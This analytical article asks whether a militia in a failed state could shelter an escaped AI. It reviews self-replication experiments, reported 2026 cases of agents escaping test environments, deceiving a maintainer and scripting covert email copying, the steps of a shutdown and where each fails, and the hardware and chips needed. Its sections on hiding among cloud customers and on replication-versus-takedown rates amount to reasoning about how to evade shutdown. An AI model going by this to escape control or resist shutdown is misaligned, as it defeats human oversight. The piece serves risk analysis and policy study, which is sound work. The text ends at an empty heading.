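# Failed states and ungoverned territory as hosts for an uncontrolled AI

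## Uncontrolled AI, hosting and the kinds of failed state

An uncontrolled AI is an AI system that keeps running and acting even though its developer, its operator or the authorities want it stopped. It is also called "rogue AI", a phrase used in the title of a United States Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. At that hearing, Painter (2026) stressed in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do.

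Every AI runs on a computer somewhere, and in most of the world a court can order that computer switched off and have the order enforced. In a failed state this is doubtful. Suppose a militia commander holds a town and answers to no government, and an AI that has escaped its developer's control is running on machines in one of his buildings. Could he keep it running?

Hosting an uncontrolled AI means giving it the machines, power, connection and protection it needs to stay running in one place, whether knowingly or not. There is no known case of a militia or warlord doing this, and researchers have written little on the exact question. The evidence comes from related subjects: tests of AI systems, figures on hardware and electricity, and the record of fugitives who sought refuge in collapsed states. The record of fugitives applies only by analogy, and a computer differs from a fugitive in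 important ways, including that it cannot move itself to a new location.

### What a hosted system needs

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, and the developer cannot remotely shut down a copy on someone else's machine. Companies such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude) keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control and sell access. Other developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. The commander could therefore obtain a fairly capable model even if no model had escaped.

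Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less computing than training it, but large models still need accelerators, which are specialised chips, usually GPUs. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), by Air, Volkov and colleagues, the largest model copied from machine to machine filled about 119 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and ran on two data-centre accelerators. They add that the most capable models may need substantially more hardware.

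The file is easy to move, but almost everything else needed to host the system is hard to provide. The accelerators need steady electricity. The system needs an outside connection to affect anything beyond the people in the room. Someone has to be on site to replace failed fans and power supplies and to refuel the generators. Someone also has to protect the machines from thieves, rival militias and any foreign government that has decided to destroy them.

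A model can at least influence people through text. In the summer of 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 the task of breaking into a simulated network. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the model invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malware, and Anthropic found it very hard to turn the model away from the attack once it had begun. This is some evidence that an AI system will seek human help that nobody offered it, though pressing a stranger for an approval online is very different from keeping a mechanic at work in a war zone.

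### Escape, copying and survival

Reports about rogue AI tend to use "escape" for several different events. An AI may break out of a test environment, copy itself to machines outside its developer's control, or survive on such machines for months. Only the third matches the case of the commander sheltering an AI, and the evidence gets much weaker from each event to the next.

AI models have already broken out of containment. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents (models connected to tools so that they can act over many steps without a person) were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026), they turned an internal software registry into a message board, coordinated there, worked around the restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store AI models and datasets.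 They ran code on 41 workers of its production dataset server. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations that its models may have bypassed their security controls or otherwise affected their sites. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged incidents, but they traced them to misconfigured tests that had left the models connected to the internet, so those models had less containment to overcome.

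The agents at OpenAI also went unobserved for weeks before staff noticed the message board, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). This may be the nearest thing to hosting so far, with OpenAI as the unwitting host. But OpenAI owned the machines, and once its staff understood what was happening, no one armed was there to stop them from shutting the machines down.

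Disclosures have continued since the summer. Scientific American reported that, in tests by the UK institute, agents built on models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions on the open internet, most of them by Mythos 5. Hindustan Times' November 2026 round-up, *‘Significant loss of control’*, includes the newest case. OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. These are cases of trespass or preparation for it. An agent can run code on another company's server while the model directing it keeps running where it always has. No confirmed public report describes a leading model's weights leaving its developer in any of these incidents.

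Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, went further at a conference in Delhi that month. He spoke of "significant loss of control events" and said that the escaped agents had come back and taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. According to Hindustan Times, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI uses "loss of control" for a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI clearly failed to constrain its agents in July, but that does not show that it was ever unable to stop them, which is what matters for hosting.

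AI models have copied themselves to other machines in laboratory tests. Air and colleagues, who work with the research group Palisade, gave models a single instruction to break into a second machine and set up a working AI model on it. The best open-weight model produced a working copy of itself in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse the task. A larger one succeeded in 9 of 47 such runs (19%), or about 7% of all runs if its 77 refusals are included. In a separate demonstration, one model copied itself along a chain of four rented machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human intervention after the first instruction.

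This is an advance on earlier work, in which the model started with access to the second machine. But the test was much easier than spreading outside the laboratory would be. Every target had one planted weakness, no defences and the right chips already installed, and the researchers directed the model to it. They think that finding suitable machines that are both reachable and vulnerable would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, succeeded in 81% of the runs that it did not refuse, but it installed an open-weight model rather than a copy of itself, because it had no access to its own weights.

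The experiment also does not show whether a model would attempt any of this unprompted, since the instruction asked for it. Air and colleagues cite evidence in both directions on that question. In an earlier experiment, Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents describing a plan to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. But the UK institute had seen no spontaneous attempt at self-replication in its evaluations up to the end of 2025.

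There is no evidence yet on whether an uncontrolled AI could survive for months. The researchers stopped the chain of four machines while the last copy was still working, and the chain had run for hours in professionally run data centres. The closest thing to an assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether they could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months. The four companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without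 anyone announcing it, which is a reason to treat the finding as METR's considered judgement rather than an audit.

METR's definition leaves out this case, because a hosted AI would run with the knowledge and permission of at least one person, the commander, even though he shouldn't be the one giving permission. He might also make the operation more robust. If agents can start an operation but can't protect it from people who come to shut it down, a commander with armed men could in principle protect it, though this is an untested inference. On the other hand, an AI able to spread across well-run data centres in many countries would have little use for a warlord's generator. A failed state would be attractive only if authorities elsewhere were good at finding and removing the copies.

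### How the assessments have dated

The broadest official assessment, the second *International AI Safety Report*, came out in February 2026, before almost all of this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. They class loss of control as a risk from malfunctions, separate from malicious use. Hosting would fall partly under each, because someone would be keeping an uncontrolled system for his own reasons. They reported that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. They also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities.

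METR's assessment, the copying experiment and the breach of Hugging Face all followed within six months. They make the February picture out of date on what AI agents have done outside their test environments, but they change it much less on long survival, of which there is still no case.

Academic reviews lag in the same way. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They gave autonomous replication the lower grade of "speculative" because only two studies addressed it and their findings conflicted. The Palisade experiment used later models and would shift that balance, but its setting was artificial, a flaw Uuk and colleagues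 found in nearly all the studies, so one cannot safely generalise from it to the real world.

### Failed, weak and contested

The political terms are less precise. The usual starting point is Max Weber's definition of a state as the body with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a territory. A failed state is one whose government has lost effective control over most of its territory and cannot enforce law there. The term came into use to describe Somalia after the fall of its ruler Siad Barre in 1991.

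A weak state has a working, recognised government that polices its territory poorly. Nigeria, for example, has ministries, courts and an army, but has struggled for years to dislodge the jihadist group Boko Haram from parts of its north-east. The difference matters for hosting because, although a weak state may be slow to find a machine, foreign governments and companies can contact its government, which can eventually send soldiers.

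Contested territory is land that two or more armed sides are fighting over, so control of a given road may change from one month to the next. In northern Mali in 2012, Tuareg separatists proclaimed a state called Azawad, the Islamist group Ansar Dine took towns there, and the government in Bamako claimed the whole region. A de facto authority is an armed group that taxes, polices and administers territory without general recognition as its government. The Islamic State in Iraq and Syria was one at its height, with its own bureaucracy and tax system.

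These terms can all apply within one country. Somalia has a recognised government in Mogadishu, a region called Puntland that has largely run its own affairs since 1998, and districts under al-Shabaab, the jihadist movement that fights the government. Who controls the area around a computer is therefore a much better guide to what will happen to it than the country's label.

For the same reason, rankings of fragile states are of limited use here. The best known, the Fragile States Index, scores countries on twelve indicators, including refugee flows, demographic pressure and the emigration of skilled people. None of them measures whether anyone could get a particular machine switched off. The 2024 edition put Somalia, Yemen, Syria and Libya among the twenty most fragile countries, along with Nigeria and Ethiopia, which have functioning governments. Political scientists have also never agreed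 on a threshold for state failure, and critics regard the category as a pretext for intervention by stronger states.

### Who governs "ungoverned" land

"Ungoverned territory" is the most misleading term of the set. It strictly means land where no recognised government enforces rules, but readers easily take it to mean land without rules, which is rare. In *Governance without Government in Somalia* (2006/07), Ken Menkhaus, a political scientist who has worked on Somalia for decades, described how communities without a central state built order from clan elders, customary law, Islamic courts and businessmen who paid for security. *Ungoverned Spaces* (2010), edited by Anne Clunan and Harold Trinkunas, argues that in other regions too, someone else usually holds authority where the state does not.

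If this is right, and the Somali record supports it well, then when a state disappears, the power to switch off a machine passes to whoever holds the ground. The territory is therefore not a lawless zone where an AI could run undisturbed. An enforcing authority here means a body that can order a machine switched off and send people to do it. A clan council with forty armed men qualifies, and so does al-Shabaab. The commander qualifies most clearly, because he is already in the building.

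The objection only partly answers the worry, because clan elders and militia commanders can enforce rules but have no standing duty to do so for a software company in California or a court in London, and outsiders may have no channel through which to ask them. Such territory is still "ungoverned" in the narrow but useful sense that nobody there is obliged to act on a request from abroad. Land with no authority at all would make a bad host anyway, since no one there could guard the fuel. Hosting requires protection from an armed group strong enough to hold a place, and a group that strong can also seize the machines, sell them or turn them off.

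## How an uncontrolled AI is shut down, and which steps fail without a government

Shutting down an uncontrolled AI takes several steps. Someone has to notice that a system is causing harm, establish that an AI is behind it, and find the machines it runs on. A body with the authority to do so then has to order the machines switched off, and officers have to go to the building and make sure it happens. A failed state has plainly lost the power to carry out the last step, but it is less obvious what happens to the others.

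Few authors have written about the whole shutdown sequence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides it into detection, verification, containment, neutralisation and recovery, which closely follows how security teams handle computer break-ins. The paper sets aside detection, verification and geopolitics to concentrate on the later steps. For failed states, containment needs to be divided further, because finding a machine, ordering its shutdown and entering the building can each fail for a different reason.

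Suppose the same AI could run on the same two accelerators in either of two places. In the first, it rents them under a false name from a hosting company in Frankfurt, Germany, which takes it for an ordinary customer. In the second, the militia commander keeps them in a walled compound, knows the AI is running on them and refuses to give it up. In both places, the AI makes money by defrauding foreign companies over email.

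### Noticing the system

The compound hardly helps the AI at this step as long as the AI acts on the outside world, because the victims may well notice first. This summer's breach of Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, detected unusual activity only on the 19th and announced its involvement on the 21st, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. A defrauded company in Lyon would likewise complain to its bank and the police, wherever the email came from.

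In Germany, a second observer, the hosting company, sees the customer's payments and traffic and receives the complaints. In the compound, only the commander could see any of this, and he has no reason to report it.

Proposed warning systems rely on observers of this kind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades warning signs by level, and its third level requires multiple incidents in real use that show a consistent pattern across different deployments. A single AI in one compound might never get past the second level, which covers sporadic incidents. But some weaknesses in detection are the same everywhere. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection depends on testing before release and on monitoring by developers, and that open models are harder to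 monitor because people can run and modify them with little oversight. The developer of a downloaded model would not be monitoring it even if it were running in Frankfurt.

### Attributing its acts to an AI

People can also mistake an ordinary fault for the work of an AI. On 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States for nearly five hours after a communications failure. Three days later the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that an unnamed technology expert suspected "super intelligence" of contributing to this and several other outages. He offered no technical evidence, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026*, and investigators were looking at a router that a contractor had installed in Arkansas. The installation had set off around 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and overloaded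 the system. The FAA switched off its new routers the day after the interview, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware*. At the end of November the contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, according to The Daily Beast's *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon’s Outage Chaos*.

American officials could inspect every part of that network, yet this explanation still took more than two weeks and came from a company with an interest in the answer. Investigators would need the commander's consent to run such an inquiry in the compound. He could deny everything, or claim credit for an attack the AI had carried out by itself, and outsiders would struggle to disprove either claim.

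*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of crisis exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation. RAND ran the same two-hour scenario four times with different groups, involving 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts in total. They played the senior national security officials who advise the president. In the first turn, an attack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

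The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed, and the responses were incompatible. If China was behind the attack, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter any move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks, which would be very hard while mobilising against it. They therefore asked for a way to identify attackers quickly and a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. They also looked for steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

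The players judged the government's ability to switch off selected systems to be poor, even inside the United States, and noted that it would depend on the companies that build and run those systems. Their ideas for striking back at the AI ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

These exercises are good evidence of how officials and analysts reason under pressure, but much weaker evidence of what would work. Smith and colleagues told the players the right answer in the second turn, and their scenario had agents all over the world instead of one machine in one building. The compound would make the players' problem worse, because investigators who traced an attack to a militia's building would naturally conclude that the militia had done it, perhaps for a foreign patron. Governments would then respond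 to the militia and the patron. The RAND players wanted a way to capture a copy of the model and study it, and in Frankfurt the police could do this by seizing the server.

### Locating the machines

An online fraud usually leaves a network address that belongs to a company. If it is the hosting company in Frankfurt, the staff can say which rack the machine is in. If the trail passes through other countries first, the police can usually find somebody to ask for help in each of them, but this takes longer.

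An AI running in Germany may leave before investigators reach its server. In the Palisade experiment, a model copied itself through four countries in under three hours, though onto machines that the researchers had prepared. A three-week investigation could end at a server that the AI left long before.

At this step, the AI is probably worse off in the militia's compound than in Frankfurt. The trail leads to a satellite operator or a regional carrier, which knows at least roughly where its equipment is, though investigators may need someone on the ground to find the exact building. The commander cannot easily move his machines, their generator and their guards, and he has nowhere else that is equally safe. Investigators who find the building can therefore expect the machines to still be there three months later.

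### Issuing the order and enforcing it

Fraud is a crime in Germany, so prosecutors could use their ordinary powers without a special law on AI. A judge can order the seizure of a server, and in urgent cases prosecutors can order it themselves and ask a judge to confirm it later. The hosting company would very likely comply the same day, because it has a bank account, a lease and employees who wouldn't want to risk prison.

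Shutting down the AI would be harder if it had broken no identifiable law. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk. A German official who suspected that a quiet, paying customer was an escaped AI might well not know whom to call.

German authorities have also acted against hosts that resist. In September 2019, after an investigation that took years, several hundred police officers raided a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach, a small town on the Moselle, and seized the servers inside. The operators had rented the servers to drug markets and other criminal sites. They had advertised their discretion and chosen a building with thick walls. The fortified building delayed the authorities but did not stop them, and a court in Trier later convicted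 eight people.

The recognised government or a judge in London can issue the same order for the compound, but the commander can ignore it. He has no licence to lose, and the government has no officers who could enter the compound. Outsiders can only try to persuade or pay him, ask a stronger armed group to deal with him, or, as a last resort, use military force.

Gruetzemacher mentions in passing that shutting down an AI established in several countries will require either coordination between states or violations of other nations' sovereignty. Coordination works only if the other government can do what it agrees to. In a failed state, the foreign minister may agree to every request but have no control over the roads to the building where the AI is running.

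He also separates containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes it. He says an AI may survive containment, and the authorities must keep their measures in place until they have dealt with it, because dormant copies could start up again. Neutralisation generally requires physical access. Police who hold the server in Frankfurt can search it for traces of other copies and question the staff, but outsiders who have only cut the compound off cannot know whether the commander has kept the weights on a drive in his desk.

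### War and loss of control

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) address a related question, whether researchers have been right to concentrate on war between great powers. They define non-great-power conflict as all other conflict, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars that involve armed groups. They cite a count of 61 active state-based conflicts in 2024, the most since the series began in 1946. Their null hypothesis is that such wars matter much less for catastrophic AI risk than great-power war does, and the alternative is that they come within an order of magnitude of it.

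They ask whether smaller wars make great-power war more likely, and whether such wars increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism and from loss of control over AI. For each question they draw a causal model from the literature and historical cases. For the first two they also break the risk into factors that can be multiplied together. Harm from terrorism, for example, is the rate of attempts times the rate of success times the severity. They judge whether each factor is likely to rise, using the standard probability terms of British intelligence, and warn that these judgements cover only the direction of a change. They consider the links to loss of control too speculative for even rough parameters, so they assess each pathway by its plausibility, its severity and whether smaller wars add anything to what great-power war already contributes.

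One proposal describes three ways war could contribute to a loss of control over AI. In the first, the pressure of war leads armies or armed groups to deploy AI systems before anyone has made them safe. In the second, a long war wears down a fragile state's institutions, and its leaders may let AI fill gaps in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. This gives a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from those its users intended) more information and power. In the third, war makes a loss of control harder to detect and reverse, because early decisions commit the parties to a course and many AI systems interact in ways nobody foresaw.

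Kempkey and colleagues give reasons to doubt each of these pathways. Commanders in a war may become more cautious about unpredictable weapons, since a failure could be disastrous for them. AI might strengthen a fragile state's administration by improving its records and reducing corruption. All three pathways also assume that the parties to smaller wars can get highly capable AI.

The third pathway includes the three problems most relevant to a shutdown, which arise in conflict zones and correspond fairly well to the steps above. The observability problem is that monitors may lack reliable information about what an AI is doing there. The attribution problem is that they may see the harm but be unable to trace it to a rogue AI. The intervention problem is that, even if they trace it correctly, perhaps nobody has uncontested jurisdiction, physical access or enough security to inspect the system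 or shut it down.

They add a counterpoint to the first of these. Satellite imagery and open-source intelligence (analysis of public material such as photographs, social media and shipping records) could make conflict zones increasingly observable, especially with AI to do the analysis. They therefore suggest that the larger concern may be that war fragments control and makes intervention less practical. The comparison between Frankfurt and the compound supports this, because the commander's building is fairly easy to find but very hard to enter.

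Kempkey and colleagues call loss of control the most speculative of their three hypotheses and list it as a priority for further work. They consider systems that armies and governments deploy on purpose, not an escaped AI looking for a host, so their paper is not evidence that failed states shelter rogue AI. But their second pathway suggests how a militia could become a host without deciding to. A commander with nobody left to keep his accounts or translate intercepted messages might install an AI to do this work. If it later began to act on its own, he would already have supplied the machines and the guards, and he would still rely on it for daily work, which would give him a reason not to switch it off.

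### Levers outside the territory

The compound depends on foreign suppliers, which remain intact when the state around it collapses. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI depends on: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. He argues that an AI needs all five to operate worldwide, but that some of them may be enough for it to survive locally. The commander can provide a small data centre and a generator, but he can't manufacture chips or run a global network.

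Carriers can cut a territory's links to the outside, and they have done so in a country without an effective government. In November 2001 the United States named al-Barakaat, a Somali money-transfer and telephone company, as a suspected financier of al-Qaeda. Within weeks the company had lost its international lines, and the country's only internet company had closed. No Somali official had to agree to this. The shutdown hurt many people with no connection to al-Qaeda, because Somalis relied on al-Barakaat for remittances and calls. The staff of the commission on the September 11 attacks later reported that American investigators had found no direct proof of the accusation, which may well have been false.

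Satellite operators can use the same power more precisely, because they can disable individual terminals. In October 2025 SpaceX said it had switched off more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar, where militias protect several such compounds. This closely matches the case of the commander, which also involves a walled compound and online fraud.

Banks, card companies and other payment services can block accounts anywhere in the world that receive the AI's earnings or fund the commander's spending, but they first have to identify them, and cash or cryptocurrency would get around part of the block. Chip makers and the governments that license their exports can refuse to supply new accelerators and spare parts, but this is the slowest measure because chips already in the compound will normally keep working until they fail.

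All four levers depend on the willingness of a few companies and the governments that regulate them, most of them far away and fairly well run. This is a weakness for anyone who hopes to shelter an AI in a failed state, though a foreign patron with its own satellites or chip industry could make up for some of it. The levers also contain the AI without neutralising it. Without a connection, it can't defraud a company in Lyon, but it can still advise the commander on his war.

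### Hiding among ordinary customers

An AI that can rent a server in Frankfurt may not need a militia. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) examines the danger of AI systems that copy themselves outside human control. *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes month by month what this might look like, in a scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast by other authors.

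In Ånestrand's story, the first wave of rogue AIs appears in mid-2026, after a developer openly releases a model that can copy itself between cloud servers. Some users deploy it carelessly, and others release it deliberately with some starting money. By November 2026, about 100,000 copies are running. Around 70% are just trying to earn money, and they spend much of it on renting more computing power. Another 20% work in cyberwarfare with the backing of states. Governments go after the most harmful copies first. Removing all of them would require closing most of the world's data centres, which would cost far too much, so governments begin to build systems to monitor computing. By early 2027, about a million copies are running.

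These AIs operate among the paying customers of ordinary companies, so none of them needs a lawless territory. They are safe because there are many of them. When governments force cloud companies to check their customers' identities, many of the AIs get past the checks by deceiving, paying or pressuring people.

November 2026 has passed, and there is no public evidence of anything like 100,000 self-supporting AIs. A few well-hidden ones could exist unreported, but a population of that size, most of it trying to make money and much of it illegally, would be hard to miss. Ånestrand was wrong about the date, at least. In a companion post, *what if agent 4 breaks out*, he compares several such scenarios and says he isn't trying to judge which is most plausible. His timeline shows that the objection is coherent, but not how likely it is.

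His story also gives a reason to doubt that the cloud is a safe place for an AI. One provider notices several accounts that make large purchases in cryptocurrency and run unusually heavy workloads, and realises that a very capable AI may be renting its machines. It does not report this because it expects the authorities to confiscate the system without compensation. Instead, someone at the company copies the weights and sells access to them. Cloud providers can see a lot of what their customers do, and a dishonest provider in a well-governed country may exploit an AI as readily as a warlord would.

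An uncontrolled AI would not have to rent computers if it ran on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that an intruder secretly controls. IBTimes UK reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that a more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, territory would matter even less. But most hijacked computers lack the accelerator chips that a large model needs.

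To compare the two strategies, let *r* be the average number of new copies that each copy sets up in a week, and *d* the chance that someone shuts a given copy down in that week. If both stay constant, a copy lasts 1/*d* weeks and leaves *r*/*d* successors on average. The population tends to grow when *r*/*d* is above 1 and to die out when it is below 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that providers catch a tenth of the copies every week and that each copy sets up a new one every five weeks. Then *d* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.2, so a copy lasts only ten weeks on average but leaves two successors, and the population tends to grow. If stricter identity checks cut *r* to 0.05, each copy leaves an average of half a successor and the population will die out.

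A copy in the compound might face only a 1% risk of being lost each week, again an invented figure, and last about two years on average. But it has no spare machines to spread to, so no other copy would remain after it was lost. For an AI that can keep *r*/*d* above 1 in the cloud, setting up in a militia's compound would be a poor use of effort.

A physical refuge starts to matter when *r*/*d* falls below 1, that is, when well-governed countries have become good at finding copies and keeping new ones out. A copy that nobody can easily reach would then be valuable, especially if it still had a connection and could start new ones elsewhere whenever the authorities relaxed. The copy in the compound would still be running. A drive in a drawer in Hamburg would preserve the weights just as well and far more cheaply, but a person would have to plug it in.

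Even then, a failed state would not be the obvious choice. In Ånestrand's scenario, many governments make it a crime to help rogue AIs, but some welcome the extra labour. A recognised government that welcomed them could offer a national grid, legal imports and an army, which would make it a better host than any militia. At the end of the scenario, the United States and China introduce secure hardware to deny rogue AIs computing power. The strongest rogue AI can still threaten both countries with destruction, and it negotiates for its own territory in space.

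A commander with two accelerators has no such bargaining power. Measures strict enough to drive an AI out of the cloud would probably also track the sale of accelerators, making new ones hard for a militia to obtain. His compound would therefore be most useful to an AI when its machines were hard to replace.

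## Computing hardware, spare parts and technicians

How hard it would be to replace the commander's machines depends on how many the AI needs, which depends mainly on the size of the model.

### How much memory a model takes

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit into the fast memory attached to the accelerators. The memory needed, *M*, is roughly

*M* = *N* × *b*/8 + *W*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), *b* is the number of bits that store each one, and *W* is the working memory in which the model keeps track of the text it is handling. Dividing by 8 converts bits into bytes.

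The largest model in the copying experiment by Air and colleagues fits this rule. It had 122 billion parameters and filled about 119 gigabytes (GB), or about one byte (8 bits) per parameter. Its two accelerators had 160 GB of memory in total, which left about 40 GB as working memory.

The biggest open-weight models are several times larger. Models in the Kimi K2 series, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, have about a trillion parameters. At 8 bits each, the parameters take up about 1,000 GB, or 1 terabyte (TB). At 4 bits each, they take up about 0.5 TB, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

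Data-centre accelerators usually come eight to a server. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which most AI companies were buying in 2023 and 2024, has 640 GB of memory, enough only for the 4-bit version. A server with eight of the newer B200 chips has about 1.44 TB, enough for the 8-bit version with about 0.44 TB to spare. One current server can therefore hold one of the largest models that anyone can download. Models like Kimi K2 use only a few per cent of their parameters for each word they produce, but this reduces only the amount of calculation. All the parameters must stay in memory because the next word may need different ones.

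The leading closed models may be bigger, but their developers do not publish the sizes. Air and colleagues think such a model would be harder to copy than those they tested, which had 27 to 122 billion parameters and copied themselves. The AI would need more hardware, and perhaps specialised infrastructure, and it would first have to get its weights out of the developer's servers or recreate them.

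### What an AI could do at each scale

One server is enough for the AI to keep running and do several things at once. If an agent on a long task takes up 10 GB of working memory (an assumed round figure), the spare 0.44 TB holds 44 agents sharing a single copy of the weights, though each works more slowly than it would alone. That many agents are enough to defraud the company in Lyon, break into poorly defended businesses a few at a time and advise the commander on his war.

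Tens of servers would let the AI act against many targets at once. About 700 agents took part in July's breach of Hugging Face, and at 44 agents per server they would fill 16 servers. OpenAI's models may need much more memory than that figure assumes, so the comparison is only rough. Thirty servers would hold about 1,300 agents, and the AI could lose several servers and carry on, although a single raid or air strike on the compound could still destroy all thirty.

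Training a successor takes thousands of accelerators. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 accelerators in just under two months in 2024. One server with eight similar chips would need about 40 years to do the same work. Thirty servers could in theory finish in 16 months, but the result would only match a model that anyone has been able to download since December 2024. Leading developers use far more accelerators, with 220,000 to 230,000 in the first big data centre of Elon Musk's xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*.

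Some of the most serious warnings about AI concern a system that builds ever more capable versions of itself. A militia could not host such a system today, but it might manage to host one that persistently commits fraud or breaks into computer networks.

The AI in the compound could get a more capable model by downloading the next open-weight release instead of training a successor. But the server would then be running a different system with its own tendencies. To carry over its goals, the AI would have to fine-tune the new model, meaning train it further on a limited amount of data. Fine-tuning needs far less hardware than training from scratch and can often be done on one or a few servers. Nobody knows whether an AI could reliably pass on its goals this way.

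### Imported chips and diverted chips

No company in a failed state makes AI accelerators. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them and has them manufactured in Taiwan, on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. South Korean firms make most of the memory. Even China, which has spent heavily on its own chip industry for a decade, still depends partly on foreign chips that export controls prohibit it from buying.

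The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it widened the restrictions and also required a licence for shipments to Libya, Somalia, Syria and Yemen. Enforcement has concentrated on China, and the policy towards China keeps changing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that by May 2026 the American government had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers under a looser policy, but none had shipped. Congress is now considering a ban on sales of the most advanced chips.

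Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Epoch, a research group, combined two estimates, one based on cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on the number of dealers in China and their sales volumes. Cases already in indictments and press reports account for nearly 300,000, though prosecutors have not yet proved most of these in court.

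Other estimates vary widely. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the total much higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted hardware, which Tom's Hardware calculates would be about 1.5 million B200 chips or 2.1 million older H200s. Either number would exceed the top of Epoch's range, though the SemiAnalysis figure may also include most of 2026.

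Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, says smuggled chips and chips rented remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. He also co-wrote the CNAS paper, and Epoch modelled its count of Chinese dealers on that paper, so agreement among these three sources is weaker evidence than it seems. SemiAnalysis has not disclosed its chip count. But all of these sources put the trade in 2024 and 2025 at tens of thousands of chips or more.

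A server with eight accelerators is about one part in 80,000 of Epoch's central estimate of diverted computing power. If controls aimed at the world's most closely watched buyer have let that much through, they probably cannot be relied on to keep a single server out of Somalia. One case on Epoch's list involved six chips. Epoch assumes, as a middle value, that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of the diverted computing power.

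There is no public evidence that data-centre accelerators have reached a militia. The illegal trade in these chips serves Chinese companies that have the money, buildings and engineers to use them, and dealers compete to supply those companies. A commander in a war zone would be a very unusual customer, and sellers might not trust him to pay.

Two cases in Epoch AI's list imply a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 for an H100, so the chips for one server would cost about $200,000. Epoch thinks illegal resale may add 50 to 100%, raising this to between $300,000 and $400,000. A large militia can afford that. United Nations experts have estimated al-Shabaab's yearly income at around $100 million. An AI that earned money by fraud might also pay for the chips itself, though the commander could sell them at any time.

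### Location checks in law and in practice

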